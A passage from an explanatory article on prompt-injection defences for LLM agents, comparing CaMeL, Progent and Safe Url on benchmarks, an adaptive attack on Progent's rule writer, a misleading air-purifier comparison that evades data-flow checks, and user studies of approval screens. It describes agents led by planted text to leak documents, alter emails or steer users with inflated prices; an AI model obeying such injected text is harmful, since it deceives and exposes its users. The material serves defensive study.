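The labels correct a weakness in Willison's original design. In that design, an attacker could not add a step to the plan either, but could get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, and the assistant would then send Bob's document there.

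*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its scope succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a lower completion rate of 67%.

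Later tests found a much larger downside. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reran CaMeL on all of AgentDojo, along with Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested both defences on a new benchmark of 60 longer tasks. The AgentDyn rows below are for GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed when there is no attack |
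|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| AgentDojo | Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| AgentDyn | None | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| AgentDyn | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% |

The AgentDojo rerun used adapters to connect CaMeL's published code to the benchmark, which may explain some of the gap between 29.9% and 77%. CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn has a clearer cause. CaMeL writes its plan in advance, so the plan may have no step for something the agent discovers along the way, such as a checkout page that requires it to log in first. Every AgentDyn task requires this kind of replanning, compared with only 6 of the 97 in AgentDojo. The researchers also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which CaMeL is designed to do when a policy check fails.

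Fixed plans suit some jobs much better than others. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think an email and calendar assistant would lose little usefulness by following one, because its steps should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. Some of these researchers also worked on CaMeL.

### Progent and an attack on its rule writer

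Progent does not fix the agent's plan in advance. A language model writes rules for which tools the agent may use and with what inputs, and ordinary code enforces them. The model can revise the rules during the task, which allows some replanning. On AgentDyn, however, the model had trouble writing accurate rules for a large set of tools, and by the later steps the rules blocked almost everything useful.

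The rule-writing model is also a possible weakness, because it uses retrieved text when it revises the rules. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried to get it to permit an unwanted action, using adaptive text that described the action as harmless, necessary and already authorised. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the rule writer, and took eight user tasks from each of three areas of AgentDojo. The table shows attack success rates averaged over three runs.

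| Area | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email, calendar and files | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

A well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as well as the standard one, since the attacker can always fall back on the standard text. The drop from 4.2% to 2.6% therefore indicates a weak attack, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that the milder wording meant for the rule writer also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried only one handwritten template, did not use automated search, and did not test an attack confined to tools that the rules already allowed. The third area, where no attack succeeded even without a defence, also lowers every mean; excluding that area, the means would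 be about 39%, 6% and 4%.

The result is still more encouraging than the detectors' collapse under adaptive attack, because an attacker has to get past a rule that code enforces. But Progent again had drawbacks, cutting the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and requiring about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds similar security tools.

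### A false comparison that breaks no rule

Suppose a user asks an agent which of two air purifiers is cheaper to run for three years. Both use filters that cost £30. Purifier A costs £120, and its page lists a filter life of three years, but the filters last only six months. Purifier B costs £150, and its page correctly lists a filter life of one year.

| | Price | Filters needed, according to the page | Total, according to the page | Filters really needed | Real total |
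|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purifier A | £120 | 1 | £150 | 6 | £300 |
| Purifier B | £150 | 3 | £240 | 3 | £240 |

The agent recommends A, which will cost the user £60 more than B. None of the defences in this section would intervene. Safe Url lets the agent open both pages because they are public. Progent has to permit reading product pages because the user asked for a comparison. CaMeL's program fetches both pages, extracts the figures, adds them up and shows the answer, exactly as written. The label on the three-year figure correctly records that it came from A's page, and the user is allowed to read the figure.

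CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks that don't affect the flow of data, which, according to Narisetty and colleagues, include misleading summaries. The exclusion follows from what the interpreter can check: which tool is about to run, where each input came from and who will receive the result. In the purifier example, all of these are as the user wanted. To detect the problem, the interpreter would need data on how long the filter lasts, which no rule about the movement of data contains. If CaMeL covered such attacks, its guarantee would depend on recognising falsehoods rather than on rules that software can enforce.

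The same gap exists when an agent writes to other people. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant told to send today's schedule to the user's boss. With a fixed plan, text planted in the calendar can't make the assistant send another email, but it can change the contents of the requested one. The boss may then miss a meeting because of an email that the user asked for and the plan allowed.

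Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL checks what goes into tools but not the agent's final answer to the user. They propose separately checking each answer for suspicious links, phrases that try to override instructions, and contradictions with the task, none of which appear in the purifier recommendation.

### What the user can check before confirming

Many systems ask the user to approve important actions, which can work well when the user sees facts that the agent can't alter. Safe Url's warning shows the address itself, so a user may notice private details in it. But if the user sees only the agent's summary, a misled agent supplies both the proposal and the reasons for accepting it.

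*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the display matters. In one example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

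Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
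| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, although people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best display. The last display's advantage over the full log is uncertain. It was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The statement of the combined effect came from recorded events, not from the agent's account of them. For the purifiers, an equally accurate record would show that the agent read two pages and compared the totals, which would give the user no reason to doubt the answer.

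People seldom notice a misleading answer unprompted. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents they had compromised, mostly through planted instructions or altered tools. In one scenario, a travel agent inflated a competitor's price to steer the user towards another company. When asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, only 8.6% of those who had seen a single general warning at the start said yes or were unsure. The figure was 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low rates overall. The alert also appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, so using it requires a way to detect suspicious output first.

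Frequent requests for approval, like frequent link warnings, risk teaching users to click through them. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's concern about this "user fatigue" and adds that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing message when jet-lagged. In interviews and other preliminary research with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people often did not notice lapses in their supervision of agents.

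Supervising an agent helps people avoid some kinds of manipulation. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen et al., 2025) compared people who used websites alone with people who supervised a browsing agent, on sites with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as boxes ticked in advance. The supervisors avoided ten of these more often than the people working alone, did equally well on four and did worse on two. They often avoided a manipulation without identifying it, by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected. An agent that repeats a false claim about a filter does nothing unexpected, so its supervisor would not have this reason to stop it.

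Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." If the user with the two purifiers tells the agent to buy A, the confirmation screen will show the right product, shop and price. Tang and colleagues recommend that such screens also show which pages and options the agent examined. That would help the user find purifier B, but they would still have to research how long A's filter lasts, which is work they had given to the agent.
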